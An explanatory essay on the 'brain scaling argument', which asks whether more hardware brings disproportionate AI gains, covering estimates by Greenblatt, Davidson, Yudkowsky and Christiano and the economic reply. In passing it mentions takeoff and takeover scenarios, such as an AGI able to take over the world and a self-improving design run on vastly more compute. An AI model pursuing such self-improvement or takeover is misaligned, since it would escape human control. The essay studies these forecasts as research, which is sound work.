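# The brain scaling argument: whether adding hardware to AI systems brings disproportionate gains

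## What the brain scaling argument says

The brain scaling argument uses biology to suggest how artificial intelligence (AI) is likely to improve. Human brains are larger than those of other apes, and humans have achieved far more, including building cities and working out the laws of motion. If the larger brain accounts for the difference, AI systems might also improve by a surprising amount when developers give them more computing hardware. That would affect how quickly AI could go from below human ability to well above it, and how much warning people would have.

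AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, briefly states the argument in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that performs about as well as humans across most cognitive tasks. The group collected and answered eleven arguments for expecting a sudden jump in progress around the arrival of AGI, and brain scaling is the second on its list.

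AI Impacts offers two supports for the argument: the gap between humans and other apes, and the differences among people. Laid out as premises, with one that the original leaves unstated (number 6), it runs like this:

1. Humans are vastly more successful in certain ways than their closest relatives.
2. The main relevant difference between humans and those relatives is brain size.
3. So a larger brain brings a very fast increase in what AI Impacts calls "impressiveness".
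4. Among people, brain size goes with intelligence, and differences in intelligence go with large differences in some important abilities, such as the ability to develop new theories in physics.
5. The fairly small differences in human brain size cause those differences in intelligence.
6. Hardware does for an AI system roughly what brain size does for an animal.
7. Therefore, once developers have an AI system of a given performance, they should expect to make disproportionately better systems by using more hardware.

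AI Impacts hedges almost every step of the argument. It presents the claim that brain size separates humans from other apes as speculation, and it calls the link between intelligence and ability in physics anecdotal. It treats the claim that larger brains make people more intelligent only as an "if". This caution is needed because brain size and intelligence could also be correlated if, for example, good childhood nutrition increased each independently. The evidence about people also covers a narrow range of brain sizes, while developers can multiply hardware by thousands. A relation that holds over a small range may flatten or steepen outside it.

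Another argument on the same page, "hominid variation", uses the same gap between humans and other apes but does not attribute it to brain size. The reasoning is that humans and their relatives are close in evolutionary time but far apart in success, so evolution may have hit a sudden rise in returns near the human level, and AI research may hit one too. Better wiring or language could explain such a rise just as well as brain size could. The brain scaling argument is a claim about hardware because it attributes the gap to size.

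The main reply is that if adding hardware generally brought outsized gains, developers would already be using extremely large amounts of it by the time any system reached a given level of AGI performance. AI Impacts thinks it would be surprising if they left such a cheap source of improvement unused until then.

The one exception to this reply is if the opportunity to gain from more hardware appears suddenly, so that nobody could have taken it earlier. AI Impacts knew of no particular reason to expect this unless there was first a sudden advance in something else, such as the discovery of a single simple algorithm behind intelligence.

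### How hardware enters an AI system

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train or run an AI system, though engineers also use the word for the chips themselves. The usual unit is the floating point operation (FLOP), a single calculation such as a multiplication. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, estimate that the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Hardware scaling means improving a system by giving it more computing hardware, which developers can do in three ways.

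Developers with more hardware can build a larger model. Today's leading systems are neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections, which are called the model's parameters. A model with more parameters needs more memory and does more arithmetic for each word it reads or writes.

Developers can also use more training compute, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the total arithmetic over the training run. For a standard language model, this is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text, so doubling both takes about four times the compute. Developers can therefore raise training compute without enlarging the model by training it on more text.

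Finally, they can spend more inference compute, which is the compute a trained system uses when it answers or acts. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the system can produce many answers and select among them, deliberate for longer, search through partial solutions or check its work. Bengio and colleagues illustrate longer deliberation with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that replied at once answered "sugar cube", while one that first considered pencils, candles and coffee beans got the right answer, a coffee bean.

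Brain size most resembles the first of these, model size. A person can think about a problem for a week, or study for ten more years, without their brain getting bigger. Evidence from brains therefore bears fairly directly on what larger models can do, and much less directly on the effects of longer training or deliberation. In 2018, AI Impacts divided computation differently, into searching for a good AI design, training a particular system and running it. The search for designs now falls under research and development, which Bengio and colleagues say accounts for most of AI companies' spending on compute.

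Algorithms improve along with hardware. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its earlier model GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests. Researchers describe such gains in terms of effective compute, the amount of compute an older method would need to reach the same performance. A new method that gets the same result from half the arithmetic doubles the effective compute of every machine that runs it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reviews estimates from several areas of computer science and finds that better algorithms often have the same effect as doubling compute every one to two years, though some areas stagnate.

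A hardware overhang is a stock of existing hardware that could be used at once if a new algorithm appeared or a restriction were lifted. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates an overhang of about ten years in chess, where good hardware existed long before the programs that made the best use of it. An overhang could be one example of the sudden opening in AI Impacts' exception.

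### How AI Impacts measures a discontinuity

A discontinuity, in AI Impacts' sense, is a single advance that lifts some measure of progress far above its past trend. The group sizes it by the number of years of earlier progress that it equals. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* works through an example. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed in the meantime, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For a steady trend, the rule is:

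size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ yearly gain on the past trend − years elapsed

If a measure grows by a constant percentage instead, the calculation uses multiples rather than units. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it represents at least ten years of progress, and large if it represents at least a hundred. It calls a discontinuity robust if a researcher judges that the new point clearly departs from an established trend, because a jump in sparse or noisy data may only mean that the earlier trend was uncertain.

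By this measure, if progress stops for a century and then a century's worth arrives in one day, the discontinuity is zero, because progress has only caught up with its trend. A fast trend also makes a discontinuity hard to achieve. Bengio and colleagues put the growth in training compute for the most compute-intensive models at about five times a year. Against that trend, a training run immediately after the previous record would need nearly ten million times as much compute (5¹⁰) to count as a ten-year discontinuity. A jump of 25 to 125 times would count as only two to three years.

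Whether a technology counts as a discontinuity also depends on the measure. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), nuclear weapons were a discontinuity of about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per weight of explosive. They were not clearly an improvement in energy per dollar, though the evidence on cost is weak. Someone who predicts a discontinuity in AI therefore has to specify the measure.

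### Three meanings of "disproportionate"

The brain scaling argument's conclusion depends on the word "disproportionately", which AI Impacts does not define. Taken most literally, the word means that performance grows faster than hardware, so doubling the hardware more than doubles performance. This is a claim about returns to hardware, meaning how much performance or value improves when developers multiply hardware by a given factor. If performance is proportional to hardware raised to the power *a*, the claim is that *a* is greater than 1.

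Language models fail this test on the loss, the measure that researchers track most closely, which is lower the better a model predicts text. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the standard result that doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by only about 5%, and halving the loss takes about 10,000 times as many parameters. The loss falls even more slowly with training compute (the exponent is 0.050), and by the same arithmetic, halving it takes about a million times the compute. Halving the loss does not mean doubling ability, though, and "impressiveness" has no unit. For most of what people care about in a mind, nobody can say what "twice as good" would be, so the literal reading is hard to test outside narrow measures.

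"Disproportionate" can also mean that performance grows faster than its own past trend, which is the sense that matters for a discontinuity. Gains can be disproportionate to hardware, the literal sense, without exceeding that trend. Suppose that performance rises with the square of hardware and that developers double their hardware every year. Performance then quadruples every year, so it grows faster than hardware but stays on its past trend.

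"Disproportionate" can also mean that a modest gain in performance has large consequences. AI Impacts, discussing a separate argument on its 2018 page, gives the example of boats that improve gradually until one, perhaps only slightly better than the last, can reach the next island. Such consequences do not require high returns to hardware. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) observes that AI progress has continued despite the diminishing returns described by the laws relating loss to compute.

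The comparison with apes best supports the claim that larger brains can have large consequences. Humans have larger brains than chimpanzees, and the results include agriculture and space travel. But this doesn't show how much better an individual human mind is on any scale, or whether the improvement came faster than earlier improvements in primate brains. A sudden jump in AI would be a departure from trend. To predict one, the argument must also assume that developers will abruptly increase their hardware or their ability to use it, and the main reply disputes this assumption.

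### AI Impacts' verdict

AI Impacts concluded that the argument "seems weak to us currently", but that further research could make it compelling. It knew of no seemingly compelling argument that a large discontinuity is more likely in AI than in technology as a whole, where such jumps are very rare. It treated the matter as open and noted that many thinkers disagreed. It also named three questions whose answers could change its mind about the arguments from brain scaling and hominid variation, which it judged together.

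1. Are individual humans radically superior to apes on particular measures of cognitive ability, and how plausible is it that evolution was selecting for those measures, perhaps indirectly? Evolution favoured animals that prospered physically and socially in the short term, and it is unclear that humans are disproportionately better at that. If apes lack science because nothing selected for it, a brain the size of a chimpanzee's might support a humanlike but somewhat weaker mind under different selection.
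2. How likely is it that better individual minds account for humans' success? The alternative that AI Impacts had in view is a new ability to share innovations across a population, in which case a larger brain would explain less of the gap.
3. How does human brain size relate, in numbers, to intelligence or to particular important skills? Researchers usually express such relations in standard deviations (SD), the common unit of spread in a population; on IQ tests one SD is 15 points. An answer would tell how many IQ points, or how much skill in physics, tend to go with one SD of extra brain volume.

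All three questions are about brains, and none covers how much AI systems gain from more hardware. The page's age helps explain this, since AI Impacts published it in February 2018, before large language models, and last updated it in May 2020, two and a half years before ChatGPT. Its examples of AI progress are chess programs and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. AI Impacts did consider that existing deep learning techniques might need only adjustment and more hardware to reach AGI. But it left the question of whether progress would then be sudden to a section on hardware, which the 2020 version still described as forthcoming.

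## The case that larger systems bring outsized gains

AI Impacts wanted to know how human brain size relates quantitatively to intelligence, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worked through the numbers in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (June 2025). He estimated how much AI systems that already match the best human professionals would improve with each tenfold increase in effective compute. One of his several estimates, in a footnote, treats the human brain as the machine being scaled up, and it gives a much larger improvement than the record of actual AI systems does.

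### From brain volume to IQ

The calculation has four steps:

1. One SD of brain volume is about 12%, so a person one SD above average has a brain about 12% larger than average.
2. Getting from an average brain to one ten times as large takes about 20 of these steps, because 1.12 multiplied by itself 20 times is roughly 10.
3. Among people, each extra SD of brain volume goes with about 0.3 SD of extra IQ.
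4. Twenty steps at 0.3 SD each come to 6 SDs, or 90 IQ points.

To apply this to AI, Greenblatt first assumes that training compute rises in proportion to brain volume. Under that assumption, ten times the compute would bring a gain of 6 standard deviations.

That is an enormous gain. Greenblatt gives a sense of the scale by imagining a profession of 2 million people. Someone 3 SDs above the median ranks about 2,700th, and 5 SDs takes a person just past the best in the field. A person at 6 SDs would be the best on 500 Earths, each with its own 2 million professionals. If the brain figure carried over to AI, a single tenfold increase in compute could take a system from the middle of a profession to well beyond anyone in it. (IQ measures spread in the whole population and this example uses spread within one profession. Greenblatt admits to mixing the two, and thinks the error is small next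 to the others.)

In step 2, Greenblatt compounds the SDs, so each one makes the brain 12% larger. If each SD instead adds a fixed amount, equal to 12% of an average brain, then a tenfold brain is 75 SDs above average and the same reasoning gives more than 22 SDs of IQ. Greenblatt's method is therefore the more cautious of the two. Data about people can't settle which method is right for a brain ten times as large, because nobody has a brain anywhere near 20 SDs above average and the two methods nearly agree for real people. A brain 3 SDs above average is 40% larger with compounding and 36% larger without it.

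He then adjusts the figure for the way developers train AI. Training works best when data grows along with the model, so a developer with ten times the compute would not normally build a model ten times as large. Compute is roughly model size times data, so ten times the compute allows a model only about 3.2 times as large (the square root of 10), trained on about 3.2 times as much data. That increase in model size corresponds to 10 SDs of brain volume instead of 20, which brings 3 SDs of IQ instead of 6.

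But the halved figure may be too low. It accounts for the compute that extra training data requires but not for the benefit of that data. People with larger brains don't get more years of experience to learn from, so the 0.3 in step 3 reflects size alone, while an AI system would gain from both size and data. Greenblatt gives this as a reason the brain evidence could understate how much AI would gain.

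It is also unclear how much computing power a larger brain adds. Synapses, the connections between neurons, are the brain's closest equivalent to a model's parameters. A larger brain has more neurons to connect, so it may have more synapses per neuron. Chimpanzees seem to have fewer synapses per neuron than humans in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. If larger brains do have more synapses per neuron, a 12% larger brain has more than 12% extra compute, and each unit of compute adds less IQ than the simple calculation implies.

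| Assumption | SDs of brain volume per tenfold compute | SDs of IQ per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows in proportion to brain volume | 20 | 6 |
| Training data grows along with model size | 10 | 3 |
| Synapses grow faster than volume (volume to the power 1.5) | 13 to 14 | 4 |
| Synapses grow with the square of volume | 10 | 3 |

For the third row Greenblatt gives 5 SDs, but his own inputs give about 4.

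Two more considerations lower the estimate. Ageing shrinks the brain and also lowers IQ in other ways, and harmful mutations may do the same, so part of the 0.3 probably isn't an effect of size. A brain ten times larger also takes ten times as much computation to run, whereas an AI system with ten times the training compute takes only about three times as much to run. After all these adjustments, Greenblatt's range from brain evidence is about 2 to 6 SDs per tenfold increase in compute.

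### Why Greenblatt trusts the AI record more

His working estimate is 1.2 SDs, well below that range. He bases it mainly on comparing successive AI models on exams and contests that people also take, and he describes it as a bit above 1 SD "with huge error bars". At that rate, a tenfold increase moves a system from the middle of a profession to about the top 12%. The same increase also allows three times as many copies of the system, each running 1.25 times as fast.

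Greenblatt puts more weight on the AI record because he is trying to predict the first year after AI systems take over AI research, and he expects that year to continue the existing trend in machine learning, at least at first. He still raises his estimate somewhat because of the brain evidence. He also expects the returns to move closer to those seen in brains as AI systems become far better than people.

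The compute needed for a given improvement depends heavily on which figure is right. Greenblatt's median guess is that effective compute would grow a millionfold in that first year. If each tenfold increase adds 1.2 SDs, that growth would add 7.2 SDs, enough to take systems from just below the best humans to about 6 SDs above them. If each tenfold increase adds 6 SDs, the same improvement would take only about 16 times the compute.

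The strongest version of the brain scaling argument rests on this gap. AI systems may have gained only about 1 SD per tenfold increase so far, but the gain could rise to 4 to 6 SDs around the level of AGI, and systems would then pass through the human range in months or perhaps weeks. Greenblatt considers this plausible but unlikely. It would depart markedly from the past trend, and the only support for it in these numbers is that brains appear to follow a steeper curve than today's models.

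### Davidson's comparison with chimpanzees

Tom Davidson used similar evidence in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He asked how much more effective compute it would take to get from an AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to one that can do all of them. He weighted each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means an organisation could profitably put the AI to work on the task within a year.

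Humans have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzees. Davidson suggests that even chimpanzees optimised for human tasks perhaps couldn't do 20% of them, so a threefold increase in size may take a system from below 20% to 100%. A model three times as large, trained on three times the data, needs nine times the compute, which Davidson rounds to ten. He adds that the real requirement could be smaller, because humans spend only one to two times as long learning as chimpanzees do. A model that gets three times the data might therefore gain more from the increase in size than our ancestors did.

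Like Greenblatt, Davidson extrapolates from IQ. He assumes that a 10% larger brain adds about 5 IQ points, so a tenfold brain adds about 120 (he calls this "extrapolating heroically"). He thinks 120 points would be enough to take AI from doing 20% of tasks to doing all of them. A model ten times as large might need 100 times the training compute, which suggests that doing all tasks takes about 100 times the training compute of doing 20%. Davidson's slope is about a third steeper than Greenblatt's, so he gets 8 SDs from a tenfold brain, while Greenblatt gets 6.

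Davidson's best guess for the gap is 10,000 times rather than either of these results, and he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of his study, lists the comparisons with animal and human brains as low-end estimates. They assume that ability runs along a single scale, so that an AI able to do 20% of tasks is like a slightly dim person or a bright ape. But computers already do some things far better than people, such as memorising and working without rest. The chimpanzee is probably a poor stand-in for such an AI, which could use those strengths to take over a fifth of human work while remaining hopeless at the rest, and might still be a very long way from AGI.

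The size of the gap matters because developers could cross a small one largely by spending more. They can raise the share of the world's AI chips they use for a single training run, and Davidson guesses that this share could triple each year until it reaches a limit. He estimates that, without any help from AI itself, a 10,000-fold gap would take about eight years to cross and a 100-fold gap only two or three. He put the chance of crossing the whole gap in less than a year at about 15%, even if AI improves smoothly throughout.

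### Yudkowsky on why brains grew

Davidson's comparison treats the difference between chimpanzees and humans as mostly one of brain size. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects that. He does not support the brain scaling argument, although he expects AI to improve explosively and cites the growth of human ancestors' brains as evidence. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) says that the fourfold difference in size between human and chimpanzee brains "tells us very little", because most of the difference between the species is almost certainly in the algorithms. Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly under strong pressure. If enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had been enough to produce a human, humans would probably have evolved much sooner.

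He draws a different lesson from brain growth, based on how evolution divides the body's energy among its parts. The human brain uses about 20% of that energy. Over time, evolution should reach a balance where a little extra energy adds about as much to an animal's reproductive success in the brain as in, say, the immune system. Now suppose a mutation improves the brain's wiring so that it can do the same work on 19%.

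The effect of better wiring on brain size depends on whether extra thinking still helps an animal survive and reproduce. If the animal already thinks well enough to outwit the deer it hunts, evolution will favor a smaller brain that thinks equally well. Similarly, someone whose rooms are already bright enough will spend less on lighting when more efficient bulbs become available. But if extra thinking still helps, better wiring makes each additional bit of brain more useful, and the brain grows. (Economists call the similar effect in energy use the Jevons paradox.) Because the brains of human ancestors grew, Yudkowsky concludes that better wiring raised the returns to size and that better thinking continued to increase the number of surviving offspring.

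This is evidence about brain size and algorithms improving together. As Yudkowsky points out, it shows almost nothing about what happens when size increases and the algorithm stays the same. He therefore weakens the premise that brain size is the main relevant difference between humans and other apes, but he also supports the argument in another way, because a better algorithm can make additional hardware much more valuable. He also uses the fossil record to rule out the opposite extreme, that every step up in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware. Human ancestors became much more intelligent without a hundredfold increase in brain size.

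The fossil record leaves the limits of these returns unclear. A larger head makes childbirth harder, which could explain why human brains didn't grow larger, but some people have unusually large heads without having harmed their mothers, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. Yudkowsky infers that there has been no strong pressure for larger brains in recent evolution. He can't tell whether this is because larger brains stopped producing much better thought or because better thought stopped producing more children.

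He allowed that an AI design might take off through hardware alone, much as a nuclear pile starts a chain reaction when someone adds enough uranium bricks. More computing power would make each improvement in the algorithm more valuable, and a system that could already improve itself a little might start to improve itself a lot. He worried about an incautious group running a promising design on 100,000 times as much computing power. But he saw no way to put a probability on this, and he said he knew relatively little about size as a kind of investment. In 2013, years before large language models, he thought AI had advanced mostly through better software.

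### One large mind against many small ones

A developer may have enough hardware for either one very large model or many smaller, faster ones that work together. The argument for the large model starts from the claim that one human would easily outdo a great many chimpanzees at science, even if the chimpanzees cooperated and thought at enormous speed. By the same reasoning, it is at least plausible that a single model resembling a human brain scaled up threefold would beat a large number of fast models the size of ordinary human brains. If so, hardware would be far more valuable in one large model than spread across many smaller ones.

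The usual reply is that humans didn't pull ahead through size alone. A chimpanzee learns from its own life, about 100 million seconds of experience. A human has perhaps ten times that, and also learns from other people, who pass on much of what earlier people discovered in compressed form. With language, the amount of experience a brain could learn from began to grow with the population. On this view, a larger brain may have helped bring about that change, but making brains larger again would not bring about another one like it. It would add new skills and knowledge, but developers might get more from running smaller models faster.

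Yudkowsky takes this sort of objection seriously and agrees that human ancestors crossed some thresholds that can be crossed only once, and that humanity succeeded partly by having more people who can share what they know. But he doubts that such a young species is already most of the way past them, and he is very sceptical that all the big ones are in the past. For instance, AI systems might be able to copy skills directly to each other, which people can't do.

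I think the chimpanzee comparison proves less than it seems to. Chimpanzees can't do science at all, so adding more of them doesn't help, whereas adding more ordinary human minds does. The argument applies to AI only if some important kind of thinking is as far beyond us as science is beyond chimpanzees. Nobody can name one, but that doesn't rule it out, since chimpanzees couldn't have named science either.

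A 1999 chess game offers a little evidence on how well human minds combine. Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played over the internet against a team coordinated by four young chess stars and advised by a fifth master. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Yudkowsky recounts that Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, but said he had never put so much effort into a game. Together, tens of thousands of weaker players made a very strong opponent but did not quite match one exceptional player. However, voting is a crude way to combine minds, and Yudkowsky expects machines to combine more efficiently than people do. If he is right, the case for putting all the hardware into one large mind is weaker.

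Greenblatt's estimate falls in the middle. He would use part of each tenfold increase for extra copies and speed, because some work benefits more from many workers than from smarter ones.

### The argument from Einstein

Another argument starts at the top of the human range. In 1905, while working full-time at the Swiss patent office, Albert Einstein proposed that light comes in quanta, explained Brownian motion (the jittering of small particles in a fluid), introduced special relativity and derived *E = mc²*. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, an online essay, uses his career to support two claims:

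- Einstein was only somewhat better than other leading physicists at reasoning and seeing deep connections, but he achieved far more. So around his level, a small difference in intelligence can make a large difference to what someone accomplishes.
- His brain didn't need three times the compute of an ordinary physics professor's. So small changes in a brain's "hyperparameters", the settings that determine how a learning system is built and how it learns, can make a large difference to intelligence.

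The essay concludes that AI capabilities might rise very quickly around the level of a genius, even if AI systems don't improve themselves. Either learning cascades at that level, with each insight making the next one easier, or brains gain more from small changes than today's AI models do.

Einstein's example fits the brain scaling argument poorly, because his advantage didn't come from more hardware. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the mathematician John von Neumann, who far outperformed the average scientist even though his brain wasn't twice the size of the average person's. He takes this to show that factors other than brain size can greatly increase scientific productivity. He also notes that a 25% larger brain can't by itself produce superintelligence, since some people already have brains that large. The Einstein argument better supports the separate claim that modest gains in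 ability can have large consequences.

Even there, it may have more to do with competition than with intelligence. As one commenter on *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* pointed out, someone slightly ahead of others gets the first chance to make the remaining discoveries in physics, so a small lead can look like a huge difference in ability. Greenblatt observes that the best researchers at AI companies get much more done than the median researcher, which suggests that returns to ability hold up through the human range. But a system 6 standard deviations better than the best human would be further from that human than that human is from the median, and he thinks returns could fall sharply just past the human range.

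A different commenter questioned whether Einstein had reached a threshold of general intelligence. His brain may just have been unusually well suited to abstract physics. Such reasoning was of little use to human ancestors, so there was no selection pressure to make most people good at it, even if that required only a small change. The contrast with von Neumann fits this explanation. Von Neumann apparently envied Einstein's intuition for physics, while Einstein lacked von Neumann's skill in mathematics.

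If that is why Einstein stood out, AI is less likely to make a similar leap. Developers already train their systems for abstract reasoning, so they have probably found most of the gains from small adjustments. Another participant in the discussion noted that a surprise could still happen if someone tuned a fairly ordinary system for a task nobody had thought to tune for, or found a better way of tuning.

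## The case that cheap gains would already have been taken

If the evidence from brains is right, ten times the hardware would lift an AI system by several standard deviations. AI Impacts replies that developers would have bought that hardware long before their systems reached human level, because a firm keeps buying something useful until the next unit is worth no more than it costs. If a million dollars' worth of chips would make a system worth two million dollars more, the developer will buy them and then consider the next million. By the time anyone gets close to AGI, developers should already have bought the hardware that brings such large gains for its price.

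### How much hardware a developer should buy

A small model makes the reasoning easier to check. Let *H* be the amount of hardware a developer buys and *p* the price per unit. The resulting system is worth, in money:

V = k × H^a

Here *k* depends on the quality of the algorithms and on what customers will pay, while *a* measures the financial returns to hardware. A system's test score may follow a quite different curve, because a slightly better score can be worth a lot of money or nothing.

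The developer's profit is V − pH. If *a* is below 1, each extra unit of hardware adds less value than the one before. One more unit adds a × k × H^(a − 1), and the developer should stop buying when this has fallen to the price. Solving for *H* gives the best purchase:

H = (ak/p)^(1/(1 − a))

For example, if *a* is 0.5, *k* is 100 and a unit costs $1, the developer should buy 2,500 units, which produce a system worth $5,000. If the price halves, the developer should buy 10,000 units, which produce a system worth $10,000. Halving the price quadruples the hardware and doubles both the system's value and the developer's spending.

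If the price of hardware falls smoothly, the amount the developer has therefore grows smoothly. If the price drops by 30% a year, the developer in this example roughly doubles its hardware every year. With *a* at 0.9, the same drop multiplies hardware by about 35 each year, which is extremely fast but still a steady trend. A discontinuity would require something in the formula to change abruptly. A sudden advance in algorithms could cause one by raising *k* or *a*, which is the exception AI Impacts allows for.

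The formula does not apply when *a* is 1 or more. When *a* is exactly 1, every unit adds the same value, so if the first is worth buying, so is every other, and the developer stops only when it runs out of money or there are no more chips to buy. When *a* is above 1, returns are literally disproportionate. Each unit adds more than the one before, so the developer has even less reason to stop.

Small purchases can still lose money in this case. Suppose a system built from *H* chips is worth *H*² dollars and chips cost $1,000 each. Then 500 chips cost $500,000 and produce a system worth $250,000. The developer breaks even at 1,000 chips, and beyond that it should spend everything it can raise.

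So truly disproportionate returns strengthen the reply. The more extra hardware brings, the sooner somebody will buy as much as they can, and after that hardware can grow only as fast as budgets and chip production. A jump could still come when a developer can first afford the break-even purchase, because the best amount to buy then goes from nothing to as much as possible. But this would help the brain scaling argument only if it happened close to AGI. If much weaker systems already sell for more than they cost, the jump happened long before AGI.

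The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes a similar argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He says that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, and that a slightly worse AGI would still transform the world. If someone can raise the money to train an AGI powerful enough to take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train a weaker system, and collect six months of enormous profits.

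### What can still jump

AI Impacts uses an imaginary gun to show what happens when value depends on a threshold. In the example, guns currently fire bullets at 100 metres per second. A gun that fires at just over 500 metres per second is a hundred times more useful than one that fires at just under 500, but extra speed otherwise helps only a little. Anyone who makes the faster gun can charge a hundred times as much, so manufacturers will keep working on it until it costs nearly a hundred times as much to produce. If they succeed, buyers get a far better gun at a far higher price. Value for money hardly changes for buyers or manufacturers, even though bullet speed may have jumped from 100 to 500 metres per second in one step.

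The economic reply therefore predicts smooth progress in what people get for their money, but allows sudden jumps in technical measures. Such a jump could give an AI system dangerous abilities, and the people at risk would be no safer because it was expensive to achieve. They might get some warning, because somebody has to spend a great deal first, but only if they can see the spending and guess what it is for.

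AI Impacts describes this as a theoretical argument and does not know how well the evidence supports it. Nuclear weapons seem to fit, since their power jumped relative to their weight but not clearly relative to their price. In a 2021 discussion with Christiano and Cotra, Yudkowsky remarked that there is surely some graph that makes even nuclear weapons look like business as usual. He is right that if the reply's defenders can choose the measure after the event, nothing will ever count against it. They can at least name value for money in advance, and Christiano used that measure in his answer. He estimated that the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, and that atomic bombs would have needed a few more years and tens of billions more to become significantly better than conventional weapons at causing destruction per dollar.

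The reply also doesn't show that returns to hardware are small. The last chip a developer buys only just pays for itself, but earlier chips may have been worth far more than they cost.

The argument also doesn't show that progress will be slow. Christiano expects AI to improve smoothly but very fast. He thinks that once AI systems produce about as much as people do in some field, they might take around a year to become twice as useful, and that the doublings could shorten to six months and then three when AI takes over AI research. He defines a "slow takeoff" as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At its recent growth of 3 to 4% a year, the economy takes about two decades to double. The AI researcher Richard Ngo points out in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that even this "slow" scenario is much faster than any mainstream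 view predicts.

### What the reply assumes about developers

The reply works if developers know roughly what more hardware would bring, can raise the money, can buy hardware in small steps and face rivals. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated a similar list of conditions. Yudkowsky accepts that a world could meet such conditions, but he doesn't think ours does.

Developers who underestimate the returns will buy too little hardware. The unused gains build up until somebody notices them, and that developer can then improve its systems abruptly. Yudkowsky thinks someone could spend $1 billion on the approach that leads to AGI before anyone else has spent $100 million on it. He cites AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing Go, as an example. Companies were investing billions in better software at the time, but no other team of similar size with access to a large company's chips was trying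 to build anything like it.

Christiano replies that Go programs could improve suddenly because hardly anyone had invested in them. Individual programmers had set the previous records before a large laboratory took up the problem. In his discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he first estimated that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, was about five years ahead of the earlier trend, then rechecked the figures and raised this to about ten. AI Impacts would call a jump of that size a substantial discontinuity. But Christiano expects such jumps to become much rarer as a technology grows more important and more people compete to improve it. In a later conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky summed up this view as the claim that a technological secret can survive only if the industry is tiny and the invention has almost no direct value.

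Yudkowsky also doubts that investors act as soon as they could. In September 2021, share prices swung sharply over the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property company, although he had been reading about them for several weeks. Stock markets have far more participants than the AI industry and are much easier to join, so he asks why AI developers should be early if even traders react late. This is a fair objection to the idea that markets have perfect foresight, but a delay of a few weeks would leave few gains unused. Developers would have to overlook cheap improvements for years before a large stock of them built up in AI.

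A lack of money can also keep a developer from adding hardware. If a developer wants ten times the hardware but can't afford it, its systems may improve abruptly when a rich backer appears. Christiano says his forecast would move towards Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research leapt from $100 billion over the whole of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

Yudkowsky thinks regulation could keep early AI systems from earning much, which would leave their developers little revenue to spend on more chips. Scientists can design a vaccine in a day, he says, but it takes years to get permission to sell it, so an AI that designs vaccines even faster would add little. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, answered that AI could bring huge gains in industries with fewer of these barriers, such as chip design, manufacturing and logistics. She noted that Google was already using machine learning to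 divide work among its own chips. Christiano does think a sudden takeoff is very likely if people refuse or are unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day become willing.

In the model, developers can also buy one unit at a time and sell a slightly better system after each purchase. Real improvements may not divide so easily into small steps. Yudkowsky's example is a self-driving car that can handle 99% of road situations, which he considers almost worthless economically. The gun example suggests that developers will pay in advance to cross a threshold like this if they know where it is. If they don't, they may stop just short of it for years, or cross it by accident.

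A slightly worse version may also come too late to help. A nuclear reactor that could almost sustain a reaction existed only an hour before the first one that could, so nobody had time to make money from it. The online essay *Foom and Doom 1* predicts something similar for any new kind of AI that learns without imitating people: making such a system useful at all would be only slightly easier than making it superintelligent. One response is that developers could combine the new method with imitation or with existing language models, and so have something to sell much earlier.

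Finally, a developer with no rivals may put off buying chips because they get cheaper every year, whereas a developer with rivals would lose customers by waiting. The developer without rivals may also hold back out of caution, or not look very hard for improvements. Its spending could then surge when a competitor arrives. Even where competition is fierce, one company can stay ahead. Yudkowsky gives the example of the chipmaker TSMC, and Intel before it.

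Lack of knowledge seems the most serious of these problems for the reply, because people don't prepare for a gain they don't know about. When developers know about a gain but can't yet afford it, they can try to raise the money, and other people can see it coming.

### Usefulness as the target

The brain scaling argument's original example is awkward for this reply. If easy improvements don't go unused for long, why did apes go without the abilities that later made humans so successful?

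Christiano, like AI Impacts, answers that evolution was selecting for something other than skill at science or technology, so simple changes that would have made apes much better at either could go unused. The trait evolution selects for changes gradually, but other abilities can change very quickly. In the gun example, bullet speed can also change quickly, because buyers want useful guns and care about speed only as far as it makes a gun more useful.

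AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems at every stage. If a simple change makes a system much more useful, they will adopt it as early as they can, even if that is slower or more expensive. The AI equivalent of a chimpanzee would therefore be far more useful than a chimpanzee, and people would already be paying for its work. Christiano concludes that usefulness will probably rise steadily. His argument holds even if developers aren't especially clever, as long as they keep choosing systems for their usefulness, which evolution never did with apes.

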